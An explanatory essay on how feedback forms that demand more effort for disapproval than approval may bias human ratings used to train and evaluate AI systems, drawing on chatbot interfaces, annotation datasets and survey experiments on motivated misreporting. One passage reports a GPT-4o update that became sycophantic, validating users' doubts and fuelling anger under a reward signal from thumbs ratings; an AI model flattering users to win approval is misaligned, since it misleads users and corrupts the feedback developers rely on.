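# Unequal justification costs for approval and disapproval in human feedback collection

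## What makes a negative judgment cost more than a positive one?

In human feedback, raters mark an AI system's outputs as good or bad, correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe. These raters may be paid annotators or ordinary chatbot users, and developers use their marks to test systems and train new versions. A negative judgment can take more work than a positive one because some feedback forms require additional information only for disapproval, such as a reason, a category of harm or a corrected answer. If that requirement makes raters disapprove less often, the records will overstate satisfaction, and developers will train on the error.

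In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly read from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had planted the figures themselves. In one version of the task, workers chose between "Correct" and "Incorrect, Enter correct value", which had an empty field to fill in. If a figure comes from the wrong year's column, a worker who accepts it clicks once and moves on to the next table, while a worker who rejects it must also type in the number from the right cell. The researchers paid a flat £1.95 for ten tables and offered half of the workers a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, so workers earned nothing for the typing itself.

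A judgment's justification cost is the time, effort or social exposure a rater incurs by having to explain, correct or document it. The extra cost of disapproval is the justification cost of a negative judgment minus that of a positive one. This difference is above zero in the emissions task. Requiring a reason for both approval and disapproval brings it close to zero, and requiring one only for approval would push it below zero.

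### From a click to a reward model

A few seconds of typing matter because developers use many of the judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data, which records human judgments of outputs, and use it to train a reward model that learns to score any answer. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model stands in for the raters because consulting them on every answer would be impractical. According to *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), fewer than a hundred thousand bits of human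 data, roughly that many either-or choices, can greatly improve a model's usefulness and safety.

A rater can judge one output on its own or compare two. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect judgments of a single output. In a comparison the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and Lambert reports that developers commonly train on data of this kind. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the choices into scores by assuming that

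P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score of an answer and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Training moves the scores until the probabilities fit the choices that raters made. Since only differences count, the winner of a comparison may still be a bad answer that happened to stand next to a worse one.

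When raters only pick the better of two answers, disapproval takes no extra work, because either choice is one click. It does take extra work when raters can also reject both answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To check whether a character keeps to its description, annotators look at two alternative replies and tag any that violate the description. They write a better reply themselves only if both fail, so an annotator who finds one tolerable avoids that work.

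RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to the textbook, lists the annotator's psychology and the interface among the things that a reward model compresses into a single number, alongside helpfulness and honesty. It is hard to say how much the interface contributes. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, since there is little research on how subtle changes affect what users do.

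### Time, effort, pay and exposure

The most obvious burden of a negative judgment is the time it takes to justify, especially for raters who work under time limits. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, reproduces the newspaper's interviews with people who rate answers for Google. One rater's time limit was cut from thirty minutes a task to fifteen, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words and sometimes more. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found that more than half of those who work to an estimated task time often consider it too short to do the task accurately. If raters this short of time must also write an explanation, they will most likely spend less time checking the answer.

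A negative judgment can also take more mental effort. Lambert counts among RLHF's core intuitions that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. When a form requires a corrected answer only from raters who disapprove, only they lose this advantage. Reviewing is tiring even without corrections. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns project leaders that it can be almost as tedious as annotating and that people avoid the effort when they can.

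Raters who earn a fixed sum per item lose pay when disapproval takes longer than approval. A rater who gets 20 cents an item and needs a minute for each makes $12 an hour. If disapproval adds half a minute, the items she rejects pay $8 an hour. Such workers often put in unpaid hours already. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them without pay. Ordinary chatbot users have no pay to lose, and hourly workers lose none by filling in a form unless a timer or a quota pressures them to work quickly. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open AI training jobs that stated an hourly rate.

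The last part is exposure to review or dispute. A bare thumbs-up gives a supervisor little to object to, but a written claim that an answer is wrong may itself be wrong, and somebody can check it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article on people who train AI systems, reports that finished tasks at the data company Mercor go to other workers for further checks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on a large public preference dataset, says that one of its two vendors lets annotators appeal bad reviews, bad ratings and disciplinary actions. Raters elsewhere may have less recourse. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes clients who accept or reject tasks in seemingly arbitrary ways, and recommends that platforms set up mediation. None of this shows that supervisors check disapprovals more closely than approvals. Where supervisors look for errors that raters missed, approvals may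 even expose raters more. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also cautions that most evidence on working conditions comes from content moderation and similar jobs, and that direct evidence on people who rank answers for RLHF remains limited.

### Finding a fault and stating it

Justification cost includes the work of stating a fault but not of finding it, because a conscientious rater has to look for faults before reaching either verdict. Approval can even require a longer search, since a responsible rater must read to the end before approving but may stop at the first serious error when disapproving.

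The effort of stating a negative judgment depends on how much detail the feedback must include. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three levels of negative feedback: saying only that the model is wrong, pointing out the problem, and telling the model how to fix it. In one test case, the researchers altered a database command that should delete inactive accounts so that it deletes all accounts. A user could say "wrong" in a second, but would have to understand the command to point out that it deletes every account, and would need to know some of the database language to supply the missing condition.

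Developers have good reason to ask people to explain their judgments, even though this takes more effort. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise deliberately damaged answers, a small model repaired 77.9 per cent of them with feedback and 42.7 per cent without, while a larger one repaired 95.6 per cent with feedback and 86.3 per cent without. The gains were also large with feedback taken from real conversations, although the model that counted the repairs agreed much less well with human checkers in that case.

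Noticing a fault and explaining it are separate kinds of work, though obscure faults tend to require more of both. In the emissions task, an annotator who recognises that a figure belongs to the wrong year has usually just seen the right one, so the correction takes only a few keystrokes. The same task's rules exclude percentages, which are easy to spot, but finding the proper figure may take a long search. The distinction matters when raters approve flawed answers, because they may have missed the flaws or seen them and kept quiet to save work. The approval looks the same in both cases. Raters may also stop looking so hard for faults if they know that reporting one means filling in a form.

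### Four ways round the form

Beck and colleagues expect annotators to notice when one label requires extra work, such as a justification or a follow-up question, and to favour the label that doesn't. An annotator who thinks an output is bad but wants to avoid that work has roughly four options, which cause different kinds of damage.

An annotator who thinks a response is wrong can approve it anyway. This false approval enters the data as a positive record that nobody can tell from a sincere one. Detecting it requires an independent standard. Beck and colleagues could count undercorrections, their term for wrong suggestions that an annotator accepts, because experts had already established the right figures. Even so, an undercorrection doesn't show whether the annotator missed the error or knowingly accepted it. Most chatbot replies have no established right answer to check against.

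A user who dislikes a reply can skip the judgment, leaving her disapproval unrecorded. The missing judgment may still make the data misleading. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict signals such as a thumbs-down from the conversation, coding each reply as 1 if the signal occurred and 0 otherwise. If an annoyed user doesn't press thumbs-down, the reply is coded 0, just as it would be if the user were content. Paid raters cannot always skip a judgment. Android Authority reported on a policy that required people rating Google's Gemini to judge answers outside their expertise and add a note saying they lacked it. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), crowdworkers who handled harmful content said they wanted to skip parts of it but felt unable to because of what the task and the platform expected of them.

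Suppose a rater sees 100 replies and thinks 30 of them are bad, so that honest records would show 70 per cent approval. If she falsely approves ten of the bad ones, the rate rises to 80 per cent. If she skips those ten instead, the rate is 70 out of 90, or about 78 per cent. The inflation is nearly the same, but skipping leaves fewer records than replies, so an analyst who knows how many replies she saw can notice the gap.

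A rater can also choose a milder category. If selecting "unsafe" opens a list of harms and selecting "borderline" does not, raters will label some unsafe outputs borderline. The total number of complaints may then look about right, even though too few are serious. If the developers count borderline outputs as passes, these mislabeled outputs are in effect falsely approved.

A rater can also disapprove honestly but choose whichever reason takes the least effort to give, perhaps the first on the list or one that triggers no further questions. Her verdict is then sound, but the reason doesn't reliably explain it. This doesn't harm a reward model that learns only from verdicts, but developers who use the reasons to decide what to repair may spend their time on the wrong fault. If raters choose one reason unusually often, that is a warning sign, though it may simply be the most common fault.

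### Other reasons for a positive rating

Positive ratings can have causes unrelated to feedback forms, such as good outputs or politeness. Nie and colleagues found that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A thumbs-up on a farewell may be a courtesy, a verdict on the whole conversation or a response to flattery, the last being closest to Nie and colleagues' interpretation. In each case, it is weak evidence of that message's quality. They also noticed that users often leave early clarifying questions unrated and react to the final, concrete answer, so a missing thumbs-up doesn't necessarily mean the user was dissatisfied.

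People also like to be agreed with. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. The update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the tendency in check, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable replies, probably amplified the shift. These are early conclusions about several changes made at once, so they do not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. But the model did well in pre-launch trials with a small share of users, even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response and began withdrawing it three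 days later.

A high approval rate alone therefore cannot show which of these causes produced it, and they can act together. For example, a flattered user who would also have to fill in a form has two reasons not to click thumbs-down. But a developer can change the extra effort of disapproving without changing the outputs, which is not true of the other causes. If raters who see the same answers disapprove more often once the form is gone, the form was deterring some of them. Good answers would still earn approval without the form, and so, for the most part, would polite farewells and flattery.

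## Which feedback interfaces and rating rules ask more of a rater who disapproves?

In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot, to adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could rate each of its messages with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A thumbs-up took one click, while a thumbs-down took two because it opened a pop-up that asked the user to choose what was wrong: the message was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, or looked like spam, or there was some other problem. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked the user to write what it could have done better.

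Users could ignore that request, since they could type anything in the chat. It is less clear whether they could also close the menu, because Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, write only that users had the option of giving a reason. The researchers trained the next version of the bot on the thumbs and the chosen reasons but not on the written explanations, which took users the most effort.

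To check the users' judgments, Xu, Ju and colleagues asked paid crowdworkers to rate a sample of the messages as good or bad, with three workers rating each message. They asked for a reason only when a worker chose "bad", which weakens the check. If having to give a reason discouraged both users and crowdworkers from disapproving, both groups would approve too often, and comparing their ratings would hide part of the error.

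### Feedback forms in current chatbots

ChatGPT's feedback form has changed since 2023. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) shows that in May 2023 either thumb opened a window for written comments. A year later, a thumbs-down opened a list of categories, which take less effort than writing. OpenAI now tells users who want to report a reply to tap thumbs-down, "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern", then follow further prompts. These instructions cover only reports, so they don't show what a thumbs-up requires.

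The comment window probably took most users little effort, because they could leave it empty. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed a non-representative sample of 526 ChatGPT users. About 76 per cent had pressed a thumb and only 29 per cent had ever written a comment, so nearly half must have pressed a thumb without ever writing one. Of those who had given any feedback, 95 per cent found it easy. That last figure excludes anyone who found it tiresome and gave up before sending anything.

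Google and Microsoft treat approval and disapproval alike. In Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the user clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" and can then add a reason or a comment. Microsoft 365 Copilot opens a feedback pane after either thumb, asking what the user liked or what went wrong. It records the thumb before the user presses "Submit", so a thumbs-down counts even if the user closes the pane. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also accepts comments with either thumb. Unity's *Provide feedback in Muse Chat Editor* asks users to pick a category even after a thumbs-up, although its instructions tell them to choose the one that best describes "the issue".

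Disapproval can feel riskier than approval even when the feedback form asks the same of both. Microsoft warns people who use Copilot at work that their IT administrator can see their feedback along with their names. This applies to praise as well as complaints, but an employee may feel less comfortable criticising a tool her employer has paid for. Other privacy concerns can deter both kinds of feedback equally. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, pressing either thumb under one of Claude's replies lets the company store the entire conversation for up to five years, separately from the user's identity, and possibly train on it.

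Other companies ask for more only after a thumbs-down. Google's assistant for its cloud customers then gives users the option of sending in their question and the answer. Oracle's chatbot apologises and links to a short, optional list of reasons. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, part of Amazon Web Services' public guidelines for designing interfaces, recommends this arrangement. Either rating should produce a filled icon and a short confirmation, but a thumbs-down should also open a dialogue with a list of reasons and an optional text field, which the user can dismiss. Cloudscape advises designers to ask few questions, because a long list can make people abandon the form or avoid giving feedback at all.

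*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of such forms. It covers 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which had feedback tools. These tools nearly always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail, and many requested details only from users who disapproved. Some forms required a comment or a choice of category. Others only seemed to require one because the field was not marked optional, which may deter people just as much. Frik and colleagues point out that users who believe they must give details may leave without submitting even a thumbs-down. That would be silent disapproval in the sense used here, a negative opinion that leaves no record.

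A few products had the opposite gap, accepting only negative feedback in their mobile versions but both kinds on their websites. Satisfied users of those apps could not record their approval, so a developer who compared mobile complaints with web complaints would be comparing two different measures.

Frik and colleagues chose mostly popular, free products in English and aimed to find design problems, not count them. Six of the 32 products belonged to eBay, which funded the work and employs two of the researchers. The review is good evidence that one-sided requests occur in well-known products, but it can't be used to estimate what share of products on the market make them.

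The effect of a follow-up form depends on when the product records the rating. If the product records it at the first click, as Microsoft does, a thumbs-down still counts when the user abandons the form. But a user who has closed the same pop-up three times may stop pressing thumbs-down. If the product records the rating only when the user submits the form, it loses the ratings of everyone who gives up partway. When only a thumbs-down opens a form, all of those lost ratings are disapprovals.

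### What paid raters must do

Ordinary users can usually leave a form unfinished, but paid annotators may have to fill it in before they can finish the task. Workers who rejected figures in Beck and colleagues' emissions task had to do this, as did Meta annotators who rejected both of a character's replies.

Reviewers of other people's work face a similar imbalance if they can pass an item with a click but must comment when they send it back. The procedure in *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors are safe for students, comes close to this. Before an item could enter the test, annotators read a student's question or a longer dialogue and decided whether it fitted the risk category attached to it. They had to write a justification if they chose "invalid", "misaligned" or "borderline", but not if they accepted the item. Because even the mildest complaint, "borderline", required a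 justification, annotators could avoid writing one only by accepting the item.

Crowdworkers in a later stage of *SafeTutors* chose between "aligned", "not aligned" and "unsure". Their instructions allowed "unsure" only if they still could not decide after rereading the definition and the examples. This rule discourages workers from choosing "unsure" to avoid thinking, but it also makes "unsure" the most laborious answer for those with real doubts. A hurried worker who isn't certain will probably pick one of the other two, and her recorded answer will suggest more confidence than she had.

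As written, the rating rules for *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset of questions and AI answers with safety labels, require more of a rater for a "safe" verdict than for an "unsafe" one. More than 70 crowdworkers assessed each question and its answer against fourteen categories of harm. The pair counted as safe only if they confirmed that it posed no risk in any category, whereas a single harm made it unsafe. A form that accepted "safe" at once but opened a list of harms after "unsafe" would instead require more of raters who disapprove.

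In practice, the layout of the form could undo this. If annotators must enter yes or no for every category, both verdicts take fourteen entries. If they only tick the harms that apply, "safe" takes no ticks, so someone in a hurry can leave the list blank without considering most of the categories, and the result would look the same as if they had considered them all.

In the second stage of *BeaverTails*, annotators ranked several answers that already had safety labels. They could flag an answer if they thought its label was wrong, then carry on ranking. Flagging was an extra step whether the label was "safe" or "unsafe", so the added work fell on annotators who disagreed with a colleague, regardless of whether they approved of the AI's answer. Flags were expected to be rare, and a low number could mean that the labels were good or that correcting them did not seem worth the trouble.

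### When the rules put the burden on approval

Instructions can make one verdict harder to give than the other even if both take a single click. Suppose raters must accept an answer unless they can name a fault. A rater who suspects an answer is bad but cannot say why must then either keep looking for the fault or approve. This rule makes raters less likely to reject good answers on a whim, but it also lets through bad answers whose faults are hard to put into words.

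The instructions for PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments on mathematical reasoning, do the reverse. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of AI-written solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, with calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Any step that met neither standard was negative, so an annotator could reject a step without finding a mistake in it.

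*VersaPRM* (2025), which extends this kind of marking to subjects beyond mathematics, uses a blunter version of the rule: a step is bad if checking it would take extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or obscure references. A rater who followed this rule could avoid the work of checking by disapproving. Since *VersaPRM* relies on synthetic data, it is better evidence that such rules exist than that human annotators exploit them. The rule makes sense if the aim is to train models to reason in steps that people can check, but a reward model trained on the labels cannot distinguish steps that are wrong from steps that are merely tedious to verify, because both are labeled "bad".

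### When an early rejection ends the task

PRM800K is also the clearest case of a task that becomes shorter when the rater disapproves, but in its first phase, which supplied about 5 per cent of the labels, either verdict could add work. Annotators saw several possible next steps at each point in a solution. If all of them were negative, the annotators could write a step of their own. If at least one was acceptable, the solution continued from there, sometimes through a long series of reasonable steps that made no progress.

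Lightman and colleagues found this cumbersome, so in the second phase annotators received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Approving a ten-step solution takes ten marks, while rejecting it at the third step takes three. Stopping there kept labelling costs down and allowed a fairer comparison with a cheaper method, in which people or software judge only whether a whole solution is right. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes stopping at the first error as the usual practice in datasets of this kind.

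Annotators could abuse such a rule by rejecting a sound step in order to finish sooner, and the labels alone might not give them away. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification* notes that if every step has the same chance of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a simple pattern called a geometric distribution. Now suppose that an annotator catches every real error, which occurs with probability p at each step, but also rejects sound steps with probability q. Her chance of stopping at any step she reaches is

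p + (1 − p)q.

If p is 10 per cent and q is 5 per cent, this comes to 14.5 per cent. Her marks would then follow the same pattern as those of an honest annotator who had received somewhat worse solutions. This derivation from a simplified model shows why developers need some steps whose correct labels they already know, but it is not evidence that anybody did this.

Lightman and colleagues took such steps. Before the second phase, annotators had to mark 30 test problems and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of work and removed annotators whose quality fell too far. This would have made careless rejection risky. It would also be less tempting to annotators paid by the hour.

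False rejections would also be easy to miss because the researchers deliberately selected convincing solutions with wrong answers. Only about 13 per cent of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer, so a rater who rejected a solution at too early a step would usually be right that it contained an error and wrong only about where. A model that learns from individual steps would still learn to score a good step as a bad one.

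### When both verdicts take the same work

Approval and disapproval take equally little effort in the browser plugin described in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), which people use to donate their chatbot conversations to research. They can rate a whole conversation or, in one interface, each reply by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once.

Two datasets at the high end had annotators compare a pair of answers and write down the reason for their choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the reasons averaged 483 characters, or roughly 80 words. The guidelines for its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, limited them to one or two sentences, and the average fell to 215 characters. An annotator has to give a reason whichever answer she prefers, so she cannot save effort by favouring one side. She may still find close calls harder to explain than obvious ones, which could tempt her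 to overstate small differences, but that would not systematically favour good or bad answers.

There is little public documentation of any of these designs. Companies describe their buttons in short help pages that they can change at any time, and full instructions for paid annotators are harder to find. The table therefore shows that such designs exist, not how common they are. Its sizes are rough estimates based on the actions involved. "Small" means a click or two, "medium" means a sentence or so, and "large" means a correction or a series of further judgments.

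| Design | To approve | To disapprove | Is the difference compulsory? | Extra cost of disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's character replies | Find at least one reply acceptable | Reject both and write a better one | Yes | Above zero, large |
| Emissions figures | One click | Click and enter the right figure | Yes | Above zero, medium to large |
| *SafeTutors*, first two stages | Choose a label | Choose a label and write a justification | Yes | Above zero, medium |
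| BlenderBot 3, paid crowdworkers | Choose "good" | Choose "bad" and give a reason | Apparently | Above zero, small |
| BlenderBot 3, ordinary users | One click | Click, choose a reason, perhaps comment | Unclear for the reason; no for the comment | Above zero, small |
| Cloudscape guidelines | One click | Click, then complete or dismiss a dialogue | No | Above zero, small |
| Gemini Apps and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click, with optional details | Click, with optional details | No difference | About zero |
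| ShareLM plugin | One click | One click | No difference | Zero |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 preferences | Choose an answer and write a reason | The same, since each choice also rejects an answer | No difference | About zero |
| *BeaverTails*, first stage | Rule out fourteen harms | Identify one harm | Yes, under the written rule | Zero or below, depending on the form |
| *VersaPRM* rule | Verify the step | Mark it bad if checking takes too much effort | Yes | Below zero, medium to large |
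| PRM800K, second phase | Mark every step | Stop at the first negative step | Yes | Below zero, large for early rejections |

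## Do survey respondents change their answers to avoid follow-up questions?

Survey researchers have run experiments on this since at least the 1990s, using filter questions, whose answers decide whether further questions follow. For example, an interviewer asks whether you bought a coat last month. If you say yes, she asks when, where and for how much. If you say no, she moves on to shoes. This spares people questions that don't apply to them, but someone who did buy a coat can also avoid three questions by saying no.

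In the interleafed format, the interviewer asks the follow-up questions immediately after each filter question that gets a yes. In the grouped format, the interviewer first asks all the filter questions (whether the respondent bought a coat, shoes, shirts and so on) and then returns to the items that got a yes. Both interviews open with the same question, before respondents know that a yes leads to follow-ups. After the questions about the coat and shoes, respondents in the interleafed format can see this pattern and may start saying no. Respondents in the grouped format learn it only after answering every filter question, when denying a purchase can no longer save them any work.

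Researchers assign people to the two formats at random, so both groups should have bought about the same number of coats. If the interleafed group reports clearly fewer, the format is the likely cause. The usual explanation is motivated misreporting, which means giving a wrong answer to shorten or ease the task. In a chapter of Engel's *Survey Measurements* (2015), Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman contrast this with the more familiar case of people who answer falsely out of embarrassment, such as by hiding drug use or claiming that they voted. They add that interviewers may also elicit or record wrong answers to finish early.

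### How large is the effect?

The early experiments asked about mental health, so they could not show whether people who denied a symptom wanted to save time or did not want to discuss it. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, therefore used mostly harmless topics and varied how hard the follow-ups were. People still generally said yes less often in the interleafed format. The gap grew as they went through more filters, and it was larger when the follow-ups were harder. We would expect both patterns if people learn how the questionnaire works and then weigh the effort, whereas embarrassment explains neither pattern well.

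*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) brings together four comparisons of the two formats from three countries. Two come from a Dutch internet panel whose members answered questions about purchases such as groceries, clothes and cinema tickets, with two follow-ups for each yes. A German telephone survey covered clothing, past jobs and sources of income, with four follow-ups for each yes. In the American survey, interviewers visited people at home and asked about sport, clothes and television, with up to six follow-ups.

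| Survey | Respondents | Filter questions | "Yes" when grouped | "Yes" when interleafed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web panel, April 2012 | 3,767 | 13 | 42.9% | 36.6% | 6.3 |
| Dutch web panel, May 2012 | 3,601 | 13 | 43.3% | 35.6% | 7.7 |
| German telephone survey, 2011 | 1,200 | 18 | 42.4% | 37.9% | 4.5 |
| US face-to-face survey, 2013 | 304 | 16 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 3.3 |

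(One table in the paper has the labels of the two formats the wrong way round. The direction given here is the one in its text and its regression results.)

The gap amounts to about one filter question per person in the Dutch and German surveys and half a question in the American one. If the grouped answers are right, the interleafed format lost about 15 and 18 per cent of the true yeses in the two Dutch rounds, 11 per cent in Germany and 7 per cent in the United States. Losses of this size are enough to distort an estimate of how many people buy coffee, but they also mean that most people who should have said yes still did, even though they could see that a yes would bring more questions.

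The American result is the weakest. With only 304 respondents, a gap of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.066, just above the conventional limit of 0.05). Bach and colleagues suggest that people may answer more honestly when an interviewer is physically present. That is plausible, but the surveys also differed in country, topic and number of follow-ups.

### Who misreports, and when?

In *Motivated Misreporting in Smartphone Surveys*, Daikeler, Bach and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take more shortcuts on a phone, where the screen is small, pages load slowly and there are more distractions. They randomly assigned 3,517 members of a German online panel to a computer or a smartphone. Both groups said yes less often in the interleafed format. Phone users were no less likely to say yes than computer users, but they gave poorer answers to the follow-ups, especially in the grouped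 format.

This seems at odds with Kreuter and colleagues' finding that harder follow-ups widen the gap. One possible reason is that a small screen makes every question more tiresome, including the filters, whereas a difficult follow-up adds work only after a yes. Phone users may also have been willing to tap yes because they knew they could hurry through the follow-ups. Either way, a tiring task does not necessarily push people towards one answer, because the push depends on how much more work one answer brings than the other.

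In *Motivated Underreporting*, Eckman and Kreuter (2013) also used the Dutch panel to test whether people underreport more with practice. They repeated the April questionnaire in May and again assigned members at random to one of three versions, two of which appear in the table above. Each member therefore had a one-in-three chance of getting the same version twice. Members were again asked, for example, whether they had bought coffee to drink at home in the past month, what it cost, and how many weeks ago they had bought it.

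By May, many members had seen how the questions worked and could have said no from the start. In *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, Bach and Eckman (2018) found the format effect again but no support for the idea that answers get worse over time. In *Motivated Misreporting*, an overview of her research, Eckman describes a similar result from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, a government survey used in calculating the official measure of inflation. She and Bach followed more than 10,000 people through four rounds of the survey and found that their answers tended to improve.

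This result is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on experienced raters. But a Dutch panel member answered thirteen filter questions and then had about a month to forget them, while a paid annotator may make the same choice hundreds of times in a week. Survey panels also lose members who dislike the work, so those who stay for four rounds may be unusually conscientious.

Bach and colleagues had expected the worst answers from people who were reluctant to take part at all. They used background information to estimate how likely each person was to respond, then compared the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. The quantity of interest is a difference between two gaps:

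(interleafed − grouped, reluctant respondents) − (interleafed − grouped, willing respondents).

This subtraction allows for the possibility that reluctant people really do buy fewer things, which would lower their yeses in both formats. In the April round of the Dutch panel, the interleafed format reduced yeses by 5.5 percentage points among willing respondents and by 7.2 among reluctant ones. The difference of 1.75 points has a standard error of 1.58, so it could easily be due to chance, and there was no clear difference in the other three comparisons.

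These estimates are too imprecise to show that reluctance makes no difference. The April figures are consistent with a gap nearly twice as large among reluctant respondents as among willing ones. But in the Dutch and German surveys, even the willing quarter said yes less often when follow-ups came immediately. If raters of AI outputs behave similarly, removing the least motivated ones will probably not eliminate the problem.

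Questionnaire design also affects how often respondents give the answer that triggers follow-up questions. In the telephone and web experiments reported in *The salience of survey burden and its effect on response behavior* (Kreuter, Eckman and Tourangeau, 2019), respondents said yes more often when the follow-ups varied slightly, which made the task less repetitive. They said yes less often when the questions they no longer had to answer were greyed out. Greying out was presumably meant to help respondents navigate the questionnaire, but it also showed them how much work they had saved by saying no.

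### Dodging questions or agreeing too readily?

The gap between the formats could come from errors in either one. Survey researchers have long known of acquiescence, a tendency to answer yes to yes-or-no questions whatever their content. A long run of quick filter questions may encourage this, because saying yes to all of them is easy. Follow-ups would interrupt the run and make a careless yes awkward, since a person who claims a job she never had must then name the industry and the hours. If this explanation is right, the interleafed answers are accurate and the grouped format collects too many yeses.

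Suppose 40 of 100 people say they have had a part-time job when the questions are grouped, and 35 of another 100 say so when the questions are interleafed. If 40 people in each group had such a job, five in the interleafed group denied theirs. If only 35 did, five people who got the grouped questions claimed a job they never had. The survey answers are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an outside record of who had a job.

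In *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* (2014), Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues linked answers from the German telephone survey in the table to high-quality official data. The sample of 12,400 adults came from administrative data on the labour market. They found strong support for motivated underreporting and less for acquiescence. They conclude that respondents in the interleafed format learn that the filters trigger more questions and begin to say no to avoid them. They call their results the first clear evidence that grouping the filter questions makes the answers to them more accurate.

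Labour market data can confirm answers about jobs but not about clothing purchases, so the check covers only part of the questionnaire directly. The records are also incomplete. In *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, which reports a later survey, Eckman and Kreuter (2018) note that German social security data leave out the self-employed and civil servants, among others, so a truthful answer can look false. Such mismatches make respondents look less accurate than they are, but because respondents were randomly assigned to a format, the mismatches should be about as common in both and should not favour either.

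The 2011 experiment also checked some answers against outside data, and Kreuter and colleagues found no sign that grouping reduced errors in the filters, which they called surprising. They could validate only some items, so they may have missed an improvement, but the result is still evidence against a large and universal benefit. Eckman and colleagues report that underreporting does not always occur.

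Several experiments in different countries have shown that people say yes less often when follow-up questions come immediately. The evidence that these people are answering falsely is weaker, and comes mainly from the German record check. Bach and colleagues had no records of which respondents in the Dutch and American surveys had bought coffee or watched sport, so they relied on the German check when they treated the gap in those surveys as a measure of misreporting.

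### What grouping costs

Grouping also has a drawback. Kreuter and colleagues found more missing answers to the follow-ups in the grouped format. A respondent who has said yes to the coat can still avoid the work later by claiming not to remember the price. For an analyst, this is a better error than a false no, which looks like a real answer, but the price is still missing.

Some of those blanks may be honest. Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson (2018), in *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, report on 59 interviews in which Census Bureau staff tested questions from the Consumer Expenditure Survey. Respondents could face up to 37 filter questions before returning to an item, then between 4 and 24 follow-ups about it. Interviewers reminded them of their yes answers, but some could not remember giving them. Others lost track and described the previous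 purchase again.

Fifteen people answered some sections in each format. Ten strongly preferred the interleafed one, mostly because they could give the price while they were still thinking about the purchase. The other five preferred grouping, though three of them had trouble with reporting the same purchase twice. These were small, exploratory interviews with well-educated volunteers who received $40, and the researchers could not check anyone's answers, so the interviews are better evidence of what problems grouping can cause than of how common those problems are.

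Double reporting may also explain part of the gap between the formats when a questionnaire is long and its questions overlap. A respondent who reports her hairdryer under two headings adds a false yes to the grouped total, even if she is neither lazy nor agreeable. One respondent realised she had done this when she reached the follow-ups, and changed many of her answers to no. Double reporting is less likely with thirteen distinct products, such as coffee, tobacco and flowers.

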